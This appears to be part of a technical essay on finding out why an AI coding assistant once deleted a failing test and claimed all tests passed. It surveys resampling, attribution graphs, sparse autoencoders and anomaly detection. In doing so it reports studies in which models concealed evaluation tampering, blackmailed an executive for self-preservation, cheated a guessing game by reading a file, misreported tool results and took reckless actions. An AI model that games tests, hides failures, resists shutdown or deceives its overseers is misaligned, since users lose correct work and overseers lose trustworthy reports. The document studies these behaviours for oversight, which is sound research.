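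Another useful control is to run the same edit on other models. In one experiment, R1 found a note admitting that someone had tampered with an evaluation, and it often concealed this when asked. It did so in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from an employee. In other models the rate fell by at most half. If the new wording had simply made the note less believable, their rates should have fallen about as much as R1's. R1 also expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

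Aditya and Gerson recommend making several edits aimed at the same factor and comparing the results with other kinds of evidence, such as resampled reasoning or direct questions to the model. Agreement is more convincing if the methods have different weaknesses. For example, Kimi's justifications and its ranking of its motives both depend on the model's own account, so together they should count for less than two independent pieces of evidence.

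Shortening a long session so that replays take less compute is a large edit. Jaipersaud and Creager found that Qwen chose the harmful action more often when it had to make a tool call instead of writing free text, and less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading emails. In the email setting, most of the decline came from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. Similarly, an edit to the company's session might stop the deletions only because the assistant no longer reaches the failing test, so the company should also count how many edited runs reach it.

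For rare behaviour, the company also needs to test edits that should make no difference, such as rewording an unrelated comment. Angell and colleagues showed that rewording alone can change a risk enormously. If such edits to the recorded session change the deletion rate tenfold, a tenfold fall after removing the "obsolete" comment is no evidence that the assistant was responding to what the comment said.

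## How early steps in a run decide its outcome

Everything a model writes becomes part of its own context, so an unusual context can arise in the middle of a session even if the customer and the files supplied nothing unusual. Suppose that after several failed repairs there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant writes "This test may be out of date." Once it has written that, it deletes the test 80% of the time, and otherwise it never does. The share of runs that end in a deletion is

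$$0.001\times 0.8=0.0008$$

or 8 in 10,000. The deletion itself was no surprise when it came, because by then it was the most likely outcome. The improbable event was the sentence. To produce the company's rate of one deletion in 200,000 sessions, the sentence would need a probability of 1 in 160,000.

In any run that ends in a deletion, the probability of deletion rises from its starting value to 1. Here it starts at 0.0008, so it has to grow by a factor of 1,250. The sentence raises it to 0.8, a factor of 1,000, and everything afterwards raises it by the remaining factor of 1.25.

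### Replaying from the middle

The company can look for such a sentence by resampling, which means cutting the recorded run off at some point and generating the rest again many times. If $x$ is the original context and $s_1$ to $s_i$ are the first $i$ sentences the model wrote, the resampling score of sentence $i$ is

$$r_i=P(b\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_i)-P(b\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

This is the rate of the behaviour in replays that start just after the sentence, minus the rate in replays that start just before it. The sentence about the outdated test has a score of almost 0.8. Comparing replays from several points also separates an early decisive step from other explanations:

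| Replays start from | Early sentence decided the run | Original context made deletion likely | Rare draw at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the session | Almost no deletions | Many | Almost none |
| Just after the sentence | About 80% | Many | Almost none |
| Just before the deletion command | 80% or more | Many | Almost none |

Finding an early decisive step takes fairly few replays, even if thousands of replays from the start would produce no deletion. Scoring all 150 sentences of a run with 100 replays each takes about 15,000 replays. If the probability of a deletion rises mainly in one place, the company can instead replay from the middle 20 times, see whether most replays end in a deletion, and keep halving the part of the run that must contain the rise. Eight rounds, or 160 replays, would be enough.

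The score can mislead when the behaviour is rare. A sentence that raises the probability of a deletion from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies it by 100 but scores about 0.001, while a sentence that raises it from 20% to 80% multiplies it by 4 and scores 0.6. The company could easily find the sentence that completed the change and miss an earlier one that raised the probability by a larger factor.

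*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies resampling to the steps of an agent, such as tool calls. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then issues it. The decision to obey settled the outcome, so the refund command that followed should not be blamed. Shah compares replays from each step with the original outcome. In a replay from any point before the decision, the agent decides again and may choose differently, so even irrelevant early steps seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which replaying still clearly changes the outcome. This rule gave the right step in a small artificial model with a known cause. In the company's example, however, 20% of replays from just after the sentence avoid the deletion, so with enough replays the rule could pick a later step of little importance. Taking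 the difference between the outcome's rates in replays from just before and just after each step avoids both problems. The method also requires tools that the company can safely run again.

### Forks in the reasoning

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that replacing a single token with another probable one can change the outcome of a whole text. They took GPT-3.5's answers on seven tasks, tried the likely alternatives at each token, and generated the rest of the text repeatedly. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which the model almost always answered Mia Sara. Some of these shifts happened at spaces or punctuation marks, where a reader would be unlikely to look for them.

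Later work has mostly used whole sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with 144 sentences on average, and generated 100 continuations at each sentence. They define a sentence's counterfactual importance as

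$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the model keeps the sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it writes another sentence $T_i$ in its place. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as $S_i$, because these reveal little about whether the sentence mattered. For a sentence as rare as the one in the company's example, the condition would make almost no difference.

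Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on average than sentences that carried out calculations. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. The chance of a correct final answer was falling until sentence 13, then rose sharply when the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, did not detect this sentence's influence because the model had not yet done the calculation.

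The experiment involved only 20 solutions, to problems chosen because the model sometimes got them right and sometimes got them wrong. A single sentence can more easily raise the probability of an outcome from 50% to 90% than from 5 in a million to 80%, so the company can't infer from these results how often rare behaviour starts with one sentence.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did demand immediate answers, from three newer models. In one, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This rise came 43% to 68% of the way through the model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma model's. The researchers left out problems on which reasoning made little difference, so the pattern may be less sharp in general. A plan like the one in sentence 13 can also settle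 the answer well before the model can state it.

Agents seem to settle on actions in a similar way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which analyses about 1,000 decisions, agents typically committed to an action 49% of the way through their reasoning. The chance that the preferred action would change by the next checkpoint fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

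### Blackmail and self-preservation

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a test in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In their reasoning, models write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

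To test this, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Simple resampling gave unclear results, partly because a model that loses a sentence often writes something equivalent a few lines later. The researchers therefore removed the idea each time it reappeared, and counted the removals needed before it stopped reappearing. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, the fewest of any category. Removing them completely hardly changed what the models did; their measured importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each about 50% likely, this would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail took more removals and had larger effects.

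Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding and do not claim that it rules out self-preservation as a motive. The emails about the wipe were still in the context, and a model could respond to them without writing about its survival. But the result is evidence against the idea that these sentences led to the blackmail.

They also compared ways of changing a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, as did sentences copied from other models or other runs. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model had generated them at that point in its reasoning, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that models ignore or overwrite inserted text that does not fit their own reasoning. If the company pastes "I should keep this test" into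 the recorded run and the assistant still deletes it, the failure may be due to the wording. A better test would have the assistant generate many alternative sentences at that point and continue the run from those that express the idea.

### The note from an earlier copy

Resampling also helped to explain why DeepSeek R1 often concealed that an evaluation had been tampered with. In a note, an earlier copy of R1 said it had swapped in very easy questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. After the test, R1 had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious.

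A "no" would be honest if R1 thought the question didn't cover the note. Aditya and Gerson checked this with a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question. In the original version, it often reasoned that it was the same model that had written the note and should act consistently. This reasoning tended to come after several paragraphs weighing honesty against preventing harm, as if to decide between them.

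To find out whether these sentences mattered, the researchers restarted runs just before the first one and rejected every new sentence about the author's identity. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the author to an employee had lowered it much further, to 7.4%. The author's identity may therefore have influenced R1 in ways that R1 didn't state, although the model that screened the sentences may also have missed some.

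They then scored individual sentences by replaying the run 50 times from just before each sentence and 50 times from just after it. In a run that ended in concealment, the highest-scoring sentence was "However, the previous instance already did the tampering," at 0.207. In an honest run, two sentences about the earlier copy had the second and third highest scores, 0.175 and 0.100.

These scores are weak evidence on their own. When the rates are near 50%, a difference between two sets of 50 replays has a standard error of about 0.10. If a run had 40 sentences and none of them had any effect, the highest score would still be around 0.2 on average. Sentences about the earlier copy ranked near the top in both runs, which is stronger evidence, but the researchers resampled only those two runs. A firmer conclusion would need more runs, or new replays of just the top-scoring sentences.

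### The secret number

The clearest evidence that early steps can decide a run's outcome comes from the task in which Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by reading a file. The model had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the "higher" or "lower" hints it received were wrong 30% of the time. The guessing program's code showed where the number was stored.

The model often wrote more than 300 paragraphs of reasoning before its first action. In 47.5% of runs it considered cheating during this reasoning, typically 88% of the way through, so a reader would probably conclude that the decision came late. Aditya and Gerson looked for earlier signs by measuring, after each paragraph, the probability that the next would begin with "But maybe we can cheat". The runs fell into two groups. In one, the probability rose early and stayed mostly above about 1 in 22,000, which is high for one exact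 phrase, and about 80% of these runs ended in cheating. In the other, it dropped below about 1 in 500 million, and few runs ended in cheating.

Resampling supported this. When the researchers restarted one run from each group at every tenth paragraph, the rate of cheating stayed high for one run but was close to zero by paragraph 30 for the other. They also compared two kinds of first paragraph. The model cheated in 96 of 147 runs (65.3%) that began with one kind and 63 of 167 (37.7%) with the other, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

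The newer Kimi K2.5 is a closer match for the company's problem because it cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. The researchers kept only the first paragraph of one of those six runs and regenerated the rest 29 times. The model cheated in 25 of the 29 (86%). If all such openings had this effect, at most about 7% of the model's runs could start with one, since it cheated in only 6% overall.

The model didn't mention cheating in that paragraph. It restated the rules, noted that it could not write Python code, and guessed how the program worked. Aditya and Gerson think the runs diverged according to how much the model reasoned about its situation, such as the rules and the grading, instead of the number problem. Another model rated the first ten paragraphs of K2 Thinking's runs for this kind of reasoning, and cheating increased steadily with the rating. This is only a correlation, and the opening paragraphs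 could differ in other ways that affect cheating.

### Is the written reasoning the real cause?

A replay starts from the text alone and recomputes all the activations. If deletions are more common in replays that start after a sentence than in replays that start before it, adding the sentence must have raised their probability. But the reason stated in the sentence need not be why it had this effect, as K2.5's harmless-looking opening illustrates.

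A sentence can also state a decision without influencing it. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide which job applicants to interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. If the assistant wrote "I'll delete the test" just before doing so, replays started before that sentence might end in a deletion as often as replays started after it.

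Scalena and colleagues found that much of the reasoning after a model settles on an answer has little influence on that answer, even when the model seems to be checking its work. They randomly changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the model had settled on it, but in only 61% when they came before. The later text still had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

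What influenced the answer may also be missing from the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 runs in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then moved increasingly long portions of the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, and the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

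A rare output could build up in the same way. Ten sentences that each doubled the probability of a deletion would together multiply it by about 1,000, as much as the one sentence about the outdated test. The company would then find no single turning point. It might also find none if several lines of reasoning could each have led to the deletion, a problem Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge in their method.

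### Chance or context?

The deletion was unlikely given only what the customer and the company supplied, but likely given everything in the context when the assistant issued the command, including the assistant's own earlier sentence. Whether the deletion was due to chance or context therefore depends on whether that sentence counts as context.

Chance seems to describe the run as a whole better, because a new session with the same files and instructions would carry the same tiny risk. The original context can still matter by making the sentence more likely. If a comment in the project files raised the sentence's probability from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 1,000, the explanation should include both the comment and the random draw.

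Still, the sentence explains more than the seed does, because a similar thought about an outdated test might well lead to a deletion in other sessions. It also shows the manager how this session differed from the usual ones, although the assistant may have written it purely by chance.

The company can measure and change the model's disposition to follow the sentence with the deletion. If retraining lowered the chance of a deletion after such a sentence from 80% to 1%, there would be 80 times fewer deletions by this route. The company could confirm the drop by starting a few hundred runs just after the sentence.

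## What the model's internals show about one output

Even if the assistant's own sentence about an outdated test made the deletion likely, the company may want to know why the sentence has that effect. If the company has the model's weights, it can look at the activations that led to the token scores.

Researchers can use a model's activations to explain why each token had the probability it did, but not why the decoder drew one token over another. Replaying the run from just before the deletion command gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding, until the next token is drawn, whether that token begins a deletion or a repair.

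The model's internals can still help explain a single event. The company might ask why the token that began the deletion scored 12 points below the top token and not 30. At 30 points below, its probability would have been about 1 in 10 trillion, and the deletion would practically never have happened. Something in the computation raised the token's score well above that level. The company can look for it without a second deletion, because running the recorded text through the model once recovers nearly the same activations as in the original session.

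### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps a model took to get from one prompt to one token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Most of a model's neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the layers that contain Haiku's neurons. This network uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. A feature is a unit that often responds to one recognisable concept, such as a city or a rhyme, and only a few are active at any time. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it.

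Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model that doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers add error terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text. Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and each edge shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered another feature or the score of an output token. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little and group similar features by hand.

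The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin". A shortcut that skips Texas also contributes.

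The interventions supported this account. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Haiku to name other state capitals, but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features instead, Haiku no longer named a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

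Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are drawn from these successes, and even in them the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. The graphs also copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph might show that information from a comment in the project files promoted the deletion, but not why the model attended to that comment.

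Graphs can reveal a plan before the model writes it down. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Changing the planned word at the line break changed the ending, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they studied. Similarly, the assistant's activations might favour a deletion several sentences before the text mentions one. A replay from that point would also show that the assistant favoured a deletion.

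To explain the deleted test, the company would have to trace the score of the deletion token, or the gap between that score and the usual token's. A graph of the most probable token would explain a repair instead of the deletion. The company could then suppress a group of features and recalculate the deletion's probability. If the probability fell from 2 in a million to 2 in 100 million, those features had made the deletion 100 times as probable as it would have been without them.

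### Which features made the output likely?

Sparse autoencoders extract features more simply. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the activations at one layer with a short list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction in the activations that represents feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps almost all strengths at zero. The result shows which features are active at one point in the network, but not what they do.

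Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe OpenAI's method for finding the features (or "latents") that made an output more probable. The direct way would be to set each feature to its average value and recalculate the output's probability. OpenAI typically uses autoencoders with 2 million features, so this would take 2 million passes through the model. The researchers instead estimate all the effects at once with a first-order Taylor expansion, which assumes that the effect grows in a straight line:

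$$\Delta L_{i,t}\approx-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

$L$ is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, and $\Delta L_{i,t}$ estimates how much $L$ would rise if feature $i$ were set to its average value at token $t$. $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activations, and the second bracket is how far the feature is above its average.

The feature that differs most from its average is not necessarily a cause of the output. Suppose a feature for obsolete code is 4 units above its average in the company's session, with a slope of −0.5. The estimated change is 2, so setting the feature to its average would divide the deletion's probability by $e^2$, or about 7. If a feature for the Python language is 20 units above its average but has a slope of −0.001, setting it to its average would lower the probability by only 2%.

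Dupre la Tour and Mossing focus on one behaviour by comparing two outputs from the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtracting their scores. They use only the activations on the prompt, which are identical for both outputs, so any difference in the scores comes from the slopes. This difference shows which features favoured one output over the other.

Researchers tested the attribution method on a model that misbehaved more generally because it had been trained on inaccurate health information. Using 35 pairs of answers, they selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. They then strengthened or weakened each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More features from the attribution list than from the activity list changed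 how much the model misbehaved, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. The feature responds to heated political writing, and strengthening it made answers provocative and extreme. It also had the strongest effect of any tested feature on both kinds of misbehaviour. This shows that the feature can cause misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature caused every bad answer in which it was active.

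The straight-line assumption can fail when an output is overdetermined. For example, a feature for an "obsolete" comment and a feature for a deadline might each be enough to cause a deletion. When both are active, a small change to either has almost no effect, so both slopes are close to zero and the method may miss both causes. Refinements such as integrated gradients, which average the slope over a range of values, can help when effects saturate like this.

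The company also has only one deletion to compare with its ordinary runs, whereas OpenAI averaged over dozens of pairs. It could get more deletions from an amplified version of the assistant, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution to work best on outputs that the model itself sampled.

### Detecting unusual processing

The company may not know which features to look for. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this problem by checking whether a run's internal processing is unusual, without assuming what made it so. Researchers record the activations in a set of trusted runs and flag new runs that differ too much from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

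$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the new run's activations, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. A deviation counts for more if the trusted activations hardly vary in that direction.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from Alice's group, and were then tested on harder questions with new names from both groups. Using many names mattered because a detector could otherwise succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing.

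They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous run looks more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages across detectors for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
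| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors separated the two kinds of run perfectly or almost perfectly on arithmetic, but no detector worked well for every model and task. Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule on some other tasks, so there was little to detect, but the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where it had learned the rule. The population questions may have been an unfair test, since the correct answer was "true" in all the easy normal examples and "false" in all the hard ones.

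Such a detector could help the company distinguish a hidden trigger from a rare draw. A trigger might produce unusual activations, while a rare draw in an ordinary session would follow ordinary ones. The company should score only the part of the session before the deletion began, because the deletion command is itself unusual text.

The evidence would be modest. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.75, close to Llama's average with the better detectors, and its threshold flags 5% of ordinary sessions. If scores for sessions with and without a trigger follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would flag about 24% of sessions with a trigger. If the company starts with a 60% probability that the context was special, a flag would raise this to about 88%, and no flag would lower it to about 54%. Ten clean replays gave stronger evidence than a missing flag would when the suspected contexts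 led to a deletion 30% of the time. A customer's unusual programming language could also cause a flag.

### Can activation readings predict the effect of an edit?

An explanation of the deletion should help predict what would have prevented it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this standard to test tools that read activations. They first needed many examples of odd behaviour where the effects of prompt edits were known, so they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

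CHIVE takes prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. A language model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. For each behaviour, it runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

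In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, explained a short piece of code:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Calling them "upper" and "lower" produced errors 57% of the time. Presenting the function without the surrounding code made no real difference. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat the output as a range between a minimum and a maximum.

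The test of the tools relied on the measured effects of the edits, not on CHIVE's explanations being correct. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In half the cases the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and in the other half by at most 15.

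Sometimes the predictor could also query the target model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. The third was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

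None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, with results for two other predictors:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

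The result was the same for a small Qwen model, including when it reasoned before answering. It was also the same with more or fewer queries, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the main reason is that the tools describe the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the connection explicit in only 3 of 479 cases. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation.

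The tools changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. In one conversation about code, the autoencoder's output helped the predictor recognise that Gemma's mistaken explanation was a memorised association. In another, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

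Similar tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word showed up in the activations even though it wasn't in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place. For the same reason, these tools might help the company more with a planted backdoor than with an ordinary comment calling the test obsolete.

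The negative result doesn't cover attribution graphs checked by intervention, because the predictors could only read the activations. Letting them change the activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations. They still regard the failure on simple cases as discouraging for harder ones.

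CHIVE also left out rare behaviour, because it investigated only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses. A main run sampled about 141,000 responses, so a behaviour with a rate of one in 200,000 would have about an even chance of appearing. Even if it appeared once among 30 responses to a prompt, CHIVE would discard it.

Reading the conversation could also suggest the wrong cause. Asked to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them, the Qwen model always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit, but the choice depended largely on the show being first in the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

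### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Given one of its own conversations, each model had to predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Training improved predictions for new behaviours, including some from a different source of conversations. Both models became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at ranking edits by how likely they were to change behaviour.

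The skill also carried over to a task outside the training. Users gave their own opinion before asking whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. Before training, the smaller model predicted in every case that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and only 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model still predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where there was one, although its rankings had improved.

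The models didn't seem to use private knowledge of their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen on experiments about Llama, it predicted Llama's behaviour as well as a Llama model given the same training. Llama did equally well against Qwen when both were trained on experiments about Qwen. Other researchers had found that the same two models predicted themselves better than they predicted each other in a narrower task, so the question is still open. If models have no advantage in predicting themselves, the company would learn as much by training a different model on experiments with its assistant as by training the assistant itself.

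Training the models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled stronger models, although they helped weaker ones predict the effects of edits. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses CHIVE to produce training data, with ten responses per prompt. That is enough to measure a change of 50 points but far too few to measure rare behaviour.

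### The wrong tool result

Developers have also used activation readings to explain particular outputs before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on misrepresented tool results, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a case from the same audit. A user gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool for running code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

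The researchers read the activations with a natural-language autoencoder. It has two parts, both based on the model under study. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true, and they often contain invented details. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens more than isolated ones.

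According to the descriptions, Opus computed 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active before Opus called the tool and that they outweighed features for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had detected the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

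Two methods support this explanation, so the evidence for it is stronger than a single reading would give. A prompt edit could test it further. If Opus relied on mental arithmetic, it should report the tool's answer more often when the problem is too hard to solve without the tool.

The readings may not have been needed to find the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two earlier Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five possible explanations. Each model made ten attempts, and its first guess matched the researchers' explanation every time. The readings may still have helped the researchers choose between that explanation and other plausible ones.

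In another case from the audit, an early version of Opus answered an English message in Russian. The activation descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian. The activations from this one output helped them find the cause of a general tendency. They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

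Such readings provide stronger evidence when researchers use them to change the output. In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of Opus's activations, converted the difference between the two versions back into activations, and added it to the original activations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it had with no change or with a random change of the same kind, so the represented reward had probably influenced its choice.

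Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic concludes from the model's internals that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Karvonen and colleagues accept that detecting such states can be valuable, but warn that people often take these findings to mean that the state affected the behaviour. For example, finding that a model regarded an action as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained. They recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

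If features for concealment became active only after the assistant deleted the test, they might represent what it had just done. The company would have to look at the tokens before the command for evidence that the assistant intended to hide anything.

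## Mistake or motive: what one output shows about the model

Even if the company has found the sentence that made the deletion likely, the manager may want to know whether the assistant made an honest mistake or meant to hide its failure, because the remedy depends on the answer. If the assistant thought the test was obsolete, it may be enough for the software to ask the user before deleting a file. An assistant that wanted to hide a failing test could get around that rule by weakening the test instead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate such incidents, makes the same argument about an agent that deletes the code monitoring it.

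### From a bad act to a bad disposition

The argument from one bad act to a bad model has five steps:

1. The assistant deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed.
2. It knew that the user would not want this.
3. It went ahead because of a motive that conflicts with the user's wishes.
4. The same motive is at work in other sessions.
5. The assistant is therefore disposed to act against its users.

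Only the first step comes directly from the record. The essay calls a harmful act a mistake if the AI system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew the act violated the user's intent and did it anyway. The second step therefore decides between the two, and the deletion alone doesn't establish it. The assistant may have believed the test was out of date, taken a note in the files as an instruction, or thought the whole session was an exercise. Even its report could have been an honest statement about the remaining tests. If an honest mistake and a wish to hide the failure are equally likely to lead to this deletion, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

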